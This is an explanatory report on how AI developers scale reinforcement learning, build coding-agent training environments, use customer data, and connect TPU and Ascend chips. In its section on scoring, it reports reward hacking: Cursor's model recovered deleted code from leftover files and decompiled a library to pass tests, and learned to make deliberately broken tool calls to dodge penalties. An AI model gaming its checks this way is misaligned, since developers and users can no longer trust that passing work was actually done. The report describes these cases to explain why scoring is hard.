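Epoch AI's May 2025 article forecast that RL compute, if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months, would reach the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and reasoning models might improve more slowly. Epoch AI started from too high a figure, taking R1's RL to be about 20% of its pretraining cost instead of 3.75%. But at the assumed pace, correcting that error delays the forecast date by only two to four months.

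xAI's chart, two months later, suggested that one company had already arrived. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite there but probably not far off. If the unsourced figure of more than half is even roughly right, several companies have got there since, so the first part of the forecast has held up fairly well.

The limit on further growth in RL compute also looks real. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If RL compute had grown tenfold every four months since o3, it would have increased about 30,000-fold by October 2026, which no such budget could pay for.

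A slowdown in ability is harder to find. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts by the blogger nostalgebraist, examines the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and each company then kept its new pace. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes mark the arrival of large-scale RL. If so, Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit of a widely known idea. Others credit Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help its own researchers, and pretraining also grew again in 2026, so the index can't isolate the effect of RL.

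Developers still get gains from post-training without a new base model. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes all the progress from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to post-training. But more RL needs more tasks to train on, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that suitable ones might run short. Barber and Denain note that by September 2025 Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the automatically scored tasks in which models practise.

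## Coding agents and the value of private user data and training environments

A company that copies a reinforcement learning (RL) recipe still needs tasks to run it on, which is presumably why Anthropic discussed paying so much for RL environments. The need is especially clear for coding agents, which read, edit and run software for a user. A paper can explain how a company trained such an agent and still leave a rival without the data behind it:

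- Usage data records what people did with the agent's work, such as keeping an edit, undoing it or sending an annoyed reply.
- Expert data consists of examples, corrections or marking schemes that a company licenses or pays specialists to write.
- RL environments for coding include the software that each task runs in and a program that scores the result.

Usage data comes only from having users. Expert data matters most where no program can check the answer, as with a legal memo. Software is easier to check because a computer can run it, but scoring it reliably is still difficult.

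### Building one environment

Cursor, the company behind a popular AI code editor, makes some of its training tasks by deleting features from working software. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* outlines the method. Suppose the software is an online shop and the feature is discount codes (an invented example):

1. The developer gets the shop's code running on an isolated machine, with every library it needs and a large set of tests.
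2. An agent deletes the discount feature but keeps the rest of the shop working. The discount tests now fail, and the others still pass.
3. The model in training receives the remaining code and a request to put the feature back. It can read files, make edits and run commands, sometimes for hundreds of steps.
4. A program runs the tests and turns the result into a score.

The scoring rule can be very simple. According to Together AI, a cloud computing company, the open coding agent DeepSWE-Preview received a positive score if every test passed and zero otherwise.

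Scoring is the hard part because tests check only what their author thought of. A test can be so strict that it rejects good work or so loose that it rewards unfinished work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that public benchmarks penalise correct solutions that differ from the expected one. A model may also find the answer instead of working it out. Composer 2.5, one of Cursor's own models, found a leftover file from a Python checking tool and decoded it to recover part of a deleted function. In another task it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an outside library's interface. A test that checks only whether the feature works would give these solutions the same score as ones the model worked out itself.

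Such mistakes do the most damage on tasks the model can't yet do, because training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If one of 16 attempts passes the tests by cheating and the rest fail, R1's formula gives it an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1.73 for each success when four of the 16 succeed honestly. Cursor leaves out the formula's division by the standard deviation because it can hugely magnify small differences between equally correct attempts. Without that division, the cheating attempt still gets the larger advantage, +0.94 compared with +0.75.

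Developers increasingly use models to find these faults. Cursor uses monitoring agents. Cognition, a Cursor competitor that makes the coding agent Devin, used earlier versions of its coding model SWE-2 to tighten its scoring programs over repeated rounds, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

Environments also need a lot of ordinary computing. Cursor runs each environment in its own virtual machine, manages hundreds of thousands of these machines in a cluster and can start more than 500 a second. It runs its commercial agents on the same platform and keeps a copy of its product's servers so that the model trains with the tools customers use. A rival could learn about this system from Cursor's report but would have to build or rent an equivalent one.

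### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

When Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, its announcement did not mention that the model started from Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, but users worked it out. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation and said Cursor used it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

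Cursor then continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on mostly code before running RL in simulated Cursor sessions. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, Cursor found that versions that better predicted the company's own code scored higher after identical RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in chess.

Composer 2's base model and added RL are therefore well documented, but the role of customers' data is not. Moonshot credited Cursor's continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training". Cursor's report describes a "code-dominated data mix" and RL tasks that reflect the most common uses of the product. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base in May, and DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that model's additional training data as undisclosed.

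Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor said its own share was 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. For Composer 2, Cursor's added training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model, and for Composer 2.5 it used 5.7 times as much. DeepSeek's RL for R1, by contrast, added about 5% to the cost of V3.

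Those are shares, not totals, but a rough total is possible. If Moonshot pretrained on as much text as DeepSeek did for V3, the base took about

6 × 32 billion active weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Three times that is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That much compute would cost about $24 million on H100 chips at $2 an hour and 20% utilisation, or $95 million at 5%. The amount of text is a guess, and Cursor may have counted chip-hours instead of FLOP, which would bring the cost closer to $20 million. Under any of these assumptions, starting from an existing base model saved Cursor less than half of the total cost.

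The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares the result with the base model and two leading models. Figures in brackets are the other developers' own:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% (73.0%) | 47.3% (50.8%) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% (77.8%) | 58.0% (65.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% (75.1%) |

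Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, was nine points by Cursor's measurement, but less than one if Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 is right. CursorBench may be closer to real work, but Composer 2 also trained with the tools it uses in that test.

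The same problem affects comparisons of Composer 2.5 with the frontier. The table sets Cursor's scores, as Handy AI's *Model Drop* restates them, beside those that Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, published for Cognition:

| Test | Published by | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | Cursor | 63.2% | 64.8% | 59.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Cursor | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
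| SWE-bench Multilingual | Cognition | 71.6% | 80.5% | 76.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Cursor | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Cognition | 76.0% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Cognition | 25.6% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches the leading models on the company's own test, CursorBench, but is far behind them on Cognition's FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked it third on its index of coding agents. It cost less than a dollar per CursorBench task, while competing models cost up to $11. Cursor seems to have come close to the frontier in everyday coding, but not in every kind of coding.

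### Learning from users

Cursor does train on its users' behaviour in other ways. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor puts a version of the model into the product, collects billions of tokens of interactions and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, checks the new version on its test suites and releases it.

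In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, this improved Composer 1.5 slightly. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

Users' reactions are no easier to turn into a reward than test results. Cursor at first discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor had to change the reward both times.

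The method has worked better for a narrower task. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and gets an immediate signal when the programmer accepts or rejects it. According to ZenML, a software company that collects case studies, training on these signals cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day. A rival could copy the algorithm but would need a product with a similar number of requests to get a comparable signal.

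Usage data played a larger part in Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the new name for Elon Musk's xAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data included trillions of tokens recording how users and agents worked on code. The data also accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left that score out. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.5 beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models but not their largest and latest.

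SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, paid $60 billion for Cursor, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Semafor's *Musk acts fast, but can it last?* argues that Musk had the data centres but lacked a product in which an agent could be useful. The price is a poor guide to the value of Cursor's data, because SpaceX also acquired staff, customers and a business with a reported $2 billion or more in annualised revenue.

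### Buying, generating or downloading environments

There is little public evidence on what leading laboratories pay for environments and expert data. The billion dollars at Anthropic was a budget under discussion, not a recorded expense. The largest companies can afford a billion dollars a year, which is far more than a university group could spend.

Cursor says that some of the training environments for Grok 4.5 would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build by hand. If that meant 200 engineers working for three months at $200,000 a year each, one environment would cost $10 million. Instead, Cursor's engineers specified the problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of agents built and tested the environment. Cursor also uses earlier Composer versions to set up software for new tasks, and it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. A company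 with a strong model can therefore make environments more cheaply than one without.

Researchers also publish environments, but large collections with reliable tests are still scarce, according to *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents an automated pipeline that gathers real software tasks in any programming language. DeepSWE-Preview used 4,500 problems from another open collection, R2E-Gym, each packaged with the software it needs.

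Recorded attempts at such tasks are available too. Together AI's CoderForge-Preview contains about 160,000 attempts at tasks from three open collections, averaging 41,000 tokens each, or 6.7 billion training tokens in total. Grok 4.5's trillions of tokens of Cursor data are at least a few hundred times as much text, though probably less carefully selected. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (2026) describes more than 100 experiments on how to choose examples for training agents, in which the choice of instructions was among the most important factors. Copiers can use these results instead of repeating many of the experiments.

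Public tasks also tend to be smaller and more precisely described than real requests. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten for two widely used versions of SWE-bench. Its description is also shorter, at 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055. A company that sees many real requests has a better idea of what to simulate, and could use that knowledge even if it never trained on a customer's code.

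### Does private data give a lasting lead?

*RL in Real Life*, from the venture capital firm Greylock, argues that a product that keeps learning from its users has the "biggest self-reinforcing product moat". Users produce data that improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. Cursor Tab is good evidence that this can work.

Cognition's results are some evidence against the need for private user data. Cognition is a second small company that substantially improved a Kimi model, using RL to raise Kimi K2.7's score on FrontierCode from 30.1% to 42.3%. It has its own users, so this doesn't prove that usage data is unnecessary. But Applied Compute, which helped Cognition train a separate model called SWE-Check, says that they used public code and the product's own tools, with no customer code. A company without its own data can also distil a stronger agent's work, but it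 risks staying behind that agent.

Neither Cursor nor Cognition has caught up with GPT-6 Astra on long tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, which involves hours of work at a computer's command line, Cognition reports 27.3% for SWE-2 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports 37.6% for Grok 4.7, a later joint model built on a larger base. Differences in base models and compute could explain the gap as easily as differences in data.

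The loop also depends on keeping users, since the flow of data would shrink if programmers left because they had lost their preferred model. OpenAI planned to withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November 2026, then extended access for an unspecified time, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Simulated environments seem to have improved coding agents more than usage data has, judging by the documented gains. Composer 2 beat its base model by 25 points on CursorBench after training that Cursor describes mainly as using code and simulated sessions, while real-time RL on usage data changed users' reactions to Composer 1.5 by 2% to 3%. These measures are different, and small gains repeated every few hours could add up.

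A company could test how much its usage data helps by training two copies of one base model with equal compute, giving one the usage data and the other only tasks made from public code, and comparing them on an outside test. It could then repeat the first run with a hundredth of the data. If the score barely fell, a much smaller rival could collect enough. If the score kept rising with more data, the largest product would have an advantage that money alone might not buy. Testing both models in another company's editor would show whether the gain was a general improvement in coding or mostly familiarity with one product.

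## Google's TPU pods and Huawei's Ascend clusters

A rival with the right recipe, base model and data may still lack a suitable computing cluster. Large models run on many chips that exchange data at every step, so slow links can leave fast chips idle. Google has been designing its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the links between them for more than a decade, and has published much of the design. The Chinese company Huawei uses dense links to make up for chips that are individually weaker than Nvidia's.

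### Why the links matter as much as the chips

DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone fill nearly nine chips, and training uses many more to finish in reasonable time. Developers divide the work in four main ways, which they usually combine:

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
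| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the examples | Proposed changes to the weights, once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few of the model's layers | Results passed from one group of layers to the next |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer | Partial results within every layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of a model's experts | Tokens sent to the right experts and back, at every expert layer |

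*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), Google's account of its fourth-generation chip, describes data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. Huawei's *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* adds that data and pipeline parallelism need only modest traffic between machines. Tensor and expert parallelism need frequent small exchanges with little delay, which is why many developers keep them inside one machine.

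Scale-up links are the fast links inside a tightly coupled group of chips, and scale-out links are the slower ones between groups. In DeepSeek's H800 cluster, each group was a machine with eight chips.

Training can spend 30% of its time transferring data, according to xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*. Suppose a training step takes 70 milliseconds of calculation and 30 of transfer, and a rival has the same chips with links a quarter as fast. The rival's transfers take 120 milliseconds:

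| | Fast links | Links a quarter as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer after calculation | 100 ms | 190 ms |
| Transfer during calculation, perfectly overlapped | 70 ms | 120 ms |

Overlapping data transfer with calculation, as DeepSeek did for V3, cuts much of the time chips spend waiting for data. But once transfer takes longer than calculation, faster chips no longer help.

Slow links are a serious problem for mixture-of-experts models because any token may need an expert on any chip. They are also a problem for very large models, because developers have to split single layers across more chips than one group contains. Long documents are hard to serve over slow links because some chips process the prompt and others generate the answer, so the cache of keys and values has to move between them. DeepSeek's V3 needs 70 kilobytes of cache per token, so the cache for a million-token prompt is 70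 gigabytes, which takes 1.4 seconds to cross one of the 400-gigabit links between DeepSeek's machines.

Other work, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning (RL) or distillation, hardly needs fast links between groups, because a company can run many copies of a model side by side, each inside its own group.

### How Google builds a pod

A pod is Google's name for a set of TPUs joined by scale-up links. Its largest pods have grown like this:

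| Generation | Year | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 4,096 |
| Ironwood (seventh generation) | 2025 | 9,216 |
| TPU 8t (eighth generation, for training) | 2026 | 9,600 |

The chips form a torus, a grid whose edges wrap round to the opposite side. TPU v4 has a three-dimensional torus, in which each chip has six neighbours. Google assembles it in stages:

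1. A rack holds 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, joined by copper cables.
2. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, 96 in total.
3. Links from opposite faces go to the same switch, which closes the loops of the torus. That takes 6 × 16 ÷ 2 = 48 switches.
4. Each switch has 128 working ports, two for each cube. It can therefore connect 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips.

Google's TPU pods use optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fibre to another with tiny movable mirrors. The switches never turn the signal into electricity, so they use little power, and they can rewire the pod in milliseconds. Jouppi and colleagues put the whole optical system at under 5% of the pod's cost and under 3% of its power.

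Google introduced the optical switches mainly for scale and reliability. A large training job stops when any part of it fails, and a TPU v4 pod has 1,024 host computers with four TPUs each. If every host works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all 1,024 work at once only 36% of the time. With hosts at 99%, that almost never happens. The switches let Google assemble a job from any working cubes. Google could also use each rack as soon as it arrived, whereas it couldn't use a TPU v3 system until all 1,024 chips and every cable were in place.

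The third dimension helps when every chip sends data to every other, because more links connect the two halves of the network. With 4,096 chips, 128 links connect the halves of a 64 × 64 torus, and 512 connect the halves of a 16 × 16 × 16 torus.

The switches also let users choose how a job's chips are laid out. For one language model on 512 chips, an automated search found a layout that ran 2.3 times as fast as a novice's. For GPT-3, a similar search found one that ran 1.2 times as fast as an expert's. A rival with identical hardware but without the software and experience to configure it could lose as much speed as a new generation of chips adds.

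Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, for 50 days at 57.8% of its chips' peak speed. Meta's Llama 3.1 run reached about 35%. The chips and models differ, so the gap isn't all due to the network, but it suggests Google used its hardware efficiently.

However, Google's own calculations suggest that a rival could have done without most of this design. Jouppi and colleagues simulated a pod that used InfiniBand, a standard commercial network, instead of optical links beyond groups of eight chips. Combining results from all the chips took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, and exchanges between all pairs of chips took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long. But communication is only part of training, and the team thought the whole run might be as little as 10% slower. The InfiniBand version needed 568 switches at $15,000 to $18,000 each, or roughly $9 million, plus a network card for each chip. The slowdown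 could be considerably larger today, because the simulation ignored some processing delays and predates the widespread use of large mixture-of-experts models.

### The eighth generation

Google now makes separate chips for training and for serving. According to Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026), the training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the three-dimensional torus network. A pod of 9,600 chips shares two petabytes of memory and reaches 121 exaflops, or 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP per second, with 4-bit numbers. When a chip fails, the system replaces it with a spare and restarts from the last saved state, according to ServeTheHome.

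The serving chip, TPU 8i, abandons the torus. In an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, a message to the most distant chip takes

8 ÷ 2 + 8 ÷ 2 + 16 ÷ 2 = 16 hops

which matters little when chips mostly talk to their neighbours but slows down expert traffic. TPU 8i uses a layout called Boardfly. Four chips form a board, eight boards form a fully connected group, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups. No message among its 1,024 active chips needs more than seven hops. Google claims up to 50% lower delays for workloads that communicate heavily. Tom's Hardware traces the layout to a 2008 paper on a network called Dragonfly, so the basic idea had been public for 18 years.

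Google's new Virgo network links pods and can join more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips. It gives each chip about 400 gigabits per second, probably less than a twentieth of the bandwidth of the chip's scale-up links. Google says its software can train one model on more than a million chips with almost no loss of efficiency, but it has not published a training run that demonstrates this.

### What a reader of the papers still lacks

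The TPU v4 paper appeared three years after Google started using the chip, and Google traditionally publishes only after a system has been running for some time. Jouppi and colleagues say a machine of this kind takes two or more years to design, build and deploy. A company that started copying it in 2023 would therefore have finished in about 2025, when Google was introducing Ironwood, with more than twice as many chips per pod as TPU v4.

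A copier would also have to manufacture the parts, and Google itself relies on other companies for its TPUs. Broadcom helps design them and will do so until at least 2031, according to heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips. Each TPU 8t also needs 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce type stacked next to the processor. A rival with a finished design would have to compete with Google, Nvidia and others for factory capacity and memory, probably with smaller orders.

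Software is harder to buy than parts. Google's compiler, XLA, translates a model's code into instructions for the chips and their network, and developers can move the same code from Ironwood to the eighth generation. Outsiders can use XLA too, but in April 2026 Google's native support for PyTorch, which many of them use, was still only a preview. In September, SemiAnalysis expected the software for outside customers to mature rapidly, which implies that it still lagged behind Google's internal software.

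Google designs its chips and its Gemini models together, which helps it decide what to build. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized TPU 8i's on-chip memory for the caches of reasoning models in commercial use, and Virgo's bandwidth for training models with trillions of weights. An outsider would have to guess those needs years in advance.

Even Google can misjudge which workloads its chips will need to run, because workloads change quickly. Transformers made up 21% of the work on TPU v3 in April 2019 and 57% of training on TPU v4 in October 2022. Recurrent networks fell from 21% to 2% over the same period. Jouppi and colleagues observe that special hardware for recurrent networks would have been of little use by 2022.

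### Nvidia's racks

Nvidia sells a ready-made alternative to the pod, the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips in one rack with fast links. A slower network joins the racks. Such a rack would have spared DeepSeek much of its work on V3, because each layer's experts would have fit within it and DeepSeek would not have needed to limit each token to experts on four machines.

A rival therefore doesn't need 9,600 linked chips to run a model like V3 well. Most of Google's own jobs didn't use a full pod either. On one day in November 2022, about 73% of the TPU v4 slices in use had 384 chips or fewer, though the few large slices accounted for much more of the computing.

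Google's advantage may lie more in cost than in speed. ServerNews' *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom* reports SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood chip's total cost of ownership is about 44% below that of a GB200 chip, while its peak speed and memory bandwidth are about 10% lower. The cost per unit of peak speed is therefore about 38% lower. Google still pays Broadcom a profit margin, but SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia's is much larger and covers the whole system. A rival that buys Nvidia chips can do the same work, but it pays more or trains a smaller model.

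### Buying and renting TPUs

Google has rented out TPUs for years, and by 2023 eight of its dozens of TPU v4 pods served outside customers. Its largest TPU customer is now Anthropic, a direct competitor. In October 2025, Anthropic arranged to use up to one million TPUs, with over a gigawatt of capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic plans to secure up to one million Google TPUs by 2026*. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of them from Broadcom for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion. That is about $25,000 per purchased chip and $70,000 per rented one, though the rent presumably also covers the data centre and electricity for several years.

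In April 2026, Anthropic announced a deal for several more gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom will supply about 3.5 of them, according to its filing with US regulators, quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026) calculates that by October, Anthropic's plans for Google's chips and cloud came to roughly $400 billion, about half of its total compute commitments. The $400 billion includes $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic only expects it could spend, and cloud contracts that may not be entirely for TPUs.

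Other large companies have followed:

- Meta signed a deal to rent TPUs in February 2026, and TPUs were running in Meta's own data centres by October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.
- OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and has advertised for an engineer to adapt its leading models to them, according to Parekh.
- Oracle will rent out both eighth-generation chips from 2027, the first time a major cloud company other than Google will offer TPUs.

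Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own buildings in the second quarter of 2026, according to Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). Customers can benefit from TPUs even without using them. OpenAI reportedly got 30% lower prices from Nvidia because it could threaten to switch to TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*.

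Google decides how many TPUs to sell and keeps most of them for itself or its cloud business. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2026 that Google's first priority was "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier". So a rival can buy TPUs only after Google has met its own needs or decided that the income is worth more than the chips.

Contracts limit how far Google can use this power. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom leases unless the other defaults, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. In return, Anthropic has to pay Google for agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. Google also has a financial interest in Anthropic's success because it owns a stake and may buy up to $10 billion more in shares when Anthropic goes public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and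 TPU Use* (2026). Anthropic still warned investors that its business could suffer if a supplier curtailed, repriced or terminated its compute.

Anthropic reduces the risk by using several kinds of chip. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times) reports that some of the Nvidia capacity comes from SpaceXAI, another competitor, in deals worth up to $120.5 billion. Maintaining software for four kinds of chip takes a lot of engineering, which a smaller company might not be able to afford.

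Designing its own chips evidently did not keep Google ahead of Anthropic, a customer that could rent them. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index of publicly available models, ahead of Google's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

US export controls keep Chinese companies from simply signing similar contracts. Huawei has responded by linking many more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910 processors, Huawei's flagship AI chip of 2024. The processors occupy 12 racks and the switches another four.

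The machine has two levels of switches. Each of its 48 nodes contains eight Ascend chips and seven switch chips, and every switch chip has 16 links to the racks of switches. The links between the two levels come to

48 nodes × 7 switch chips × 16 links = 5,376

These connect to another 112 switch chips, for a total of 448, more than one for every processor. A TPU v4 pod connects over ten times as many processors with 48 optical switches, though each TPU also has a built-in router. Huawei reports that its additional hardware keeps bandwidth between nodes less than 3% lower than within a node. On DeepSeek's H800 cluster, bandwidth between nodes is a quarter of that within a node.

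SemiAnalysis compared the machine with Nvidia's rack in April 2025. These are its approximate figures, in petaflops (10^15 FLOP per second) with 16-bit numbers:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Peak speed of the system | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Power | 560 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
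| Power per petaflop | 1.9 kilowatts | 0.8 kilowatts |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast on paper as Nvidia's but needs over five times as many chips and about four times as much power. The extra 415 kilowatts cost about $290,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, much less than the hardware. The chips are the more serious cost because Huawei must make about three Ascends to match the peak speed of one Nvidia chip.

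The system works well for serving. Huawei's engineers ran DeepSeek-R1 on it, using 160 chips to generate answers. Each Ascend 910 contains two processor dies, so they put one expert on each of the 320 dies. DeepSeek's own setup uses 144 H800s, each with two specialised experts and a copy of the shared one. If a token needs two experts on the same chip, the chip has to run them one after the other. Spreading the experts out shortens the wait but increases traffic between chips, which Huawei's links can handle.

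| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910 (Huawei's tests) | H800 (DeepSeek's average) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Writing answers | 1,943 | 1,850 |

Huawei's efficiency figures imply that an Ascend 910 has a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly a quarter less than the H100. In Huawei's tests, it still generated text slightly faster than DeepSeek's H800s. The comparison favours Huawei because Huawei controlled the length of its test prompts, while DeepSeek reported an average over its deployment. Huawei's figure also allows 50 milliseconds per token. When Huawei tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip.

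### The next Ascend chips

Huawei's next design continues the same approach on a larger scale. It announced in September 2025 that its Atlas 950 system would link 8,192 chips. The table compares the chip that Tom's Hardware lists, the Ascend 950DT, with the current Google and Nvidia ones:

| | Ascend 950DT | TPU 8t | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip at low precision | 2 petaflops | 12.6 petaflops | 35 to 50 petaflops |
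| Memory | 144 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 19.2 to 22 TB/s |
| Chips in one fast group | 8,192 (planned) | 9,600 | 72 |
| Peak speed of the group | about 16 exaflops | 121 exaflops | 2.5 to 3.6 exaflops |

A full Atlas 950 would be several times as fast as a Rubin rack, but its peak speed would equal that of only about 470 Rubin chips, using the lower figure for Rubin. The gap per chip is also widening. An Ascend 910 is about a third as fast as the chip in the NVL72, while a 950DT is about a seventeenth as fast as a Rubin chip. Peak speeds at such low precision exaggerate differences in real work, and Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory and links than in arithmetic. Still, Huawei needed three chips to match the speed of one Nvidia chip in the last generation, and might need ten or more in this one.

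### Training on Ascend

The evidence that Ascend chips can train models is weaker than the evidence that they can serve them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips after the government encouraged it to. It could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office, and returned to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Ascend for inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unstable and had slow links between chips and poor software.

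Serving a model is easier than training one because a group of 160 chips can answer questions independently of the others, and if a chip fails, only its group has to restart. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. A run on 6,000 chips would need 16 CloudMatrix systems, so some of the traffic would have to use the slower links between them.

DeepSeek's recipe also didn't fit the hardware, because V3 trained with 8-bit floating-point numbers and the Ascend 910 supports only integers at 8 bits. Those integers work well enough for running a finished model, but for training, DeepSeek would have needed either a new method or 16-bit numbers, which would have given up V3's savings in memory and traffic. The 950DT supports 8-bit floating point, which should remove this obstacle.

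Large models can be trained on Ascend, however. In 2025 Huawei published papers on Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion weights trained on about 8,000 Ascend chips, and Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion weights, 39 billion of them active for any token, and was trained on about 6,000. Huawei reported that training the second model ran at 30% of the chips' peak speed, compared with 39% to 44% for DeepSeek's V3, and that the model's quality was comparable to R1's. These results come from Huawei's own engineers, who know the chips better than any customer does. In January 2026 Z.ai said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend, which shows that outside companies can train smaller models on the chips.

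In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek was still trying to move from Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Huawei claims that CANN's adapters let developers move existing PyTorch code with few changes. DeepSeek's first attempt suggests that this isn't true for very large training runs, where a small fault in the communication software can stop thousands of chips.

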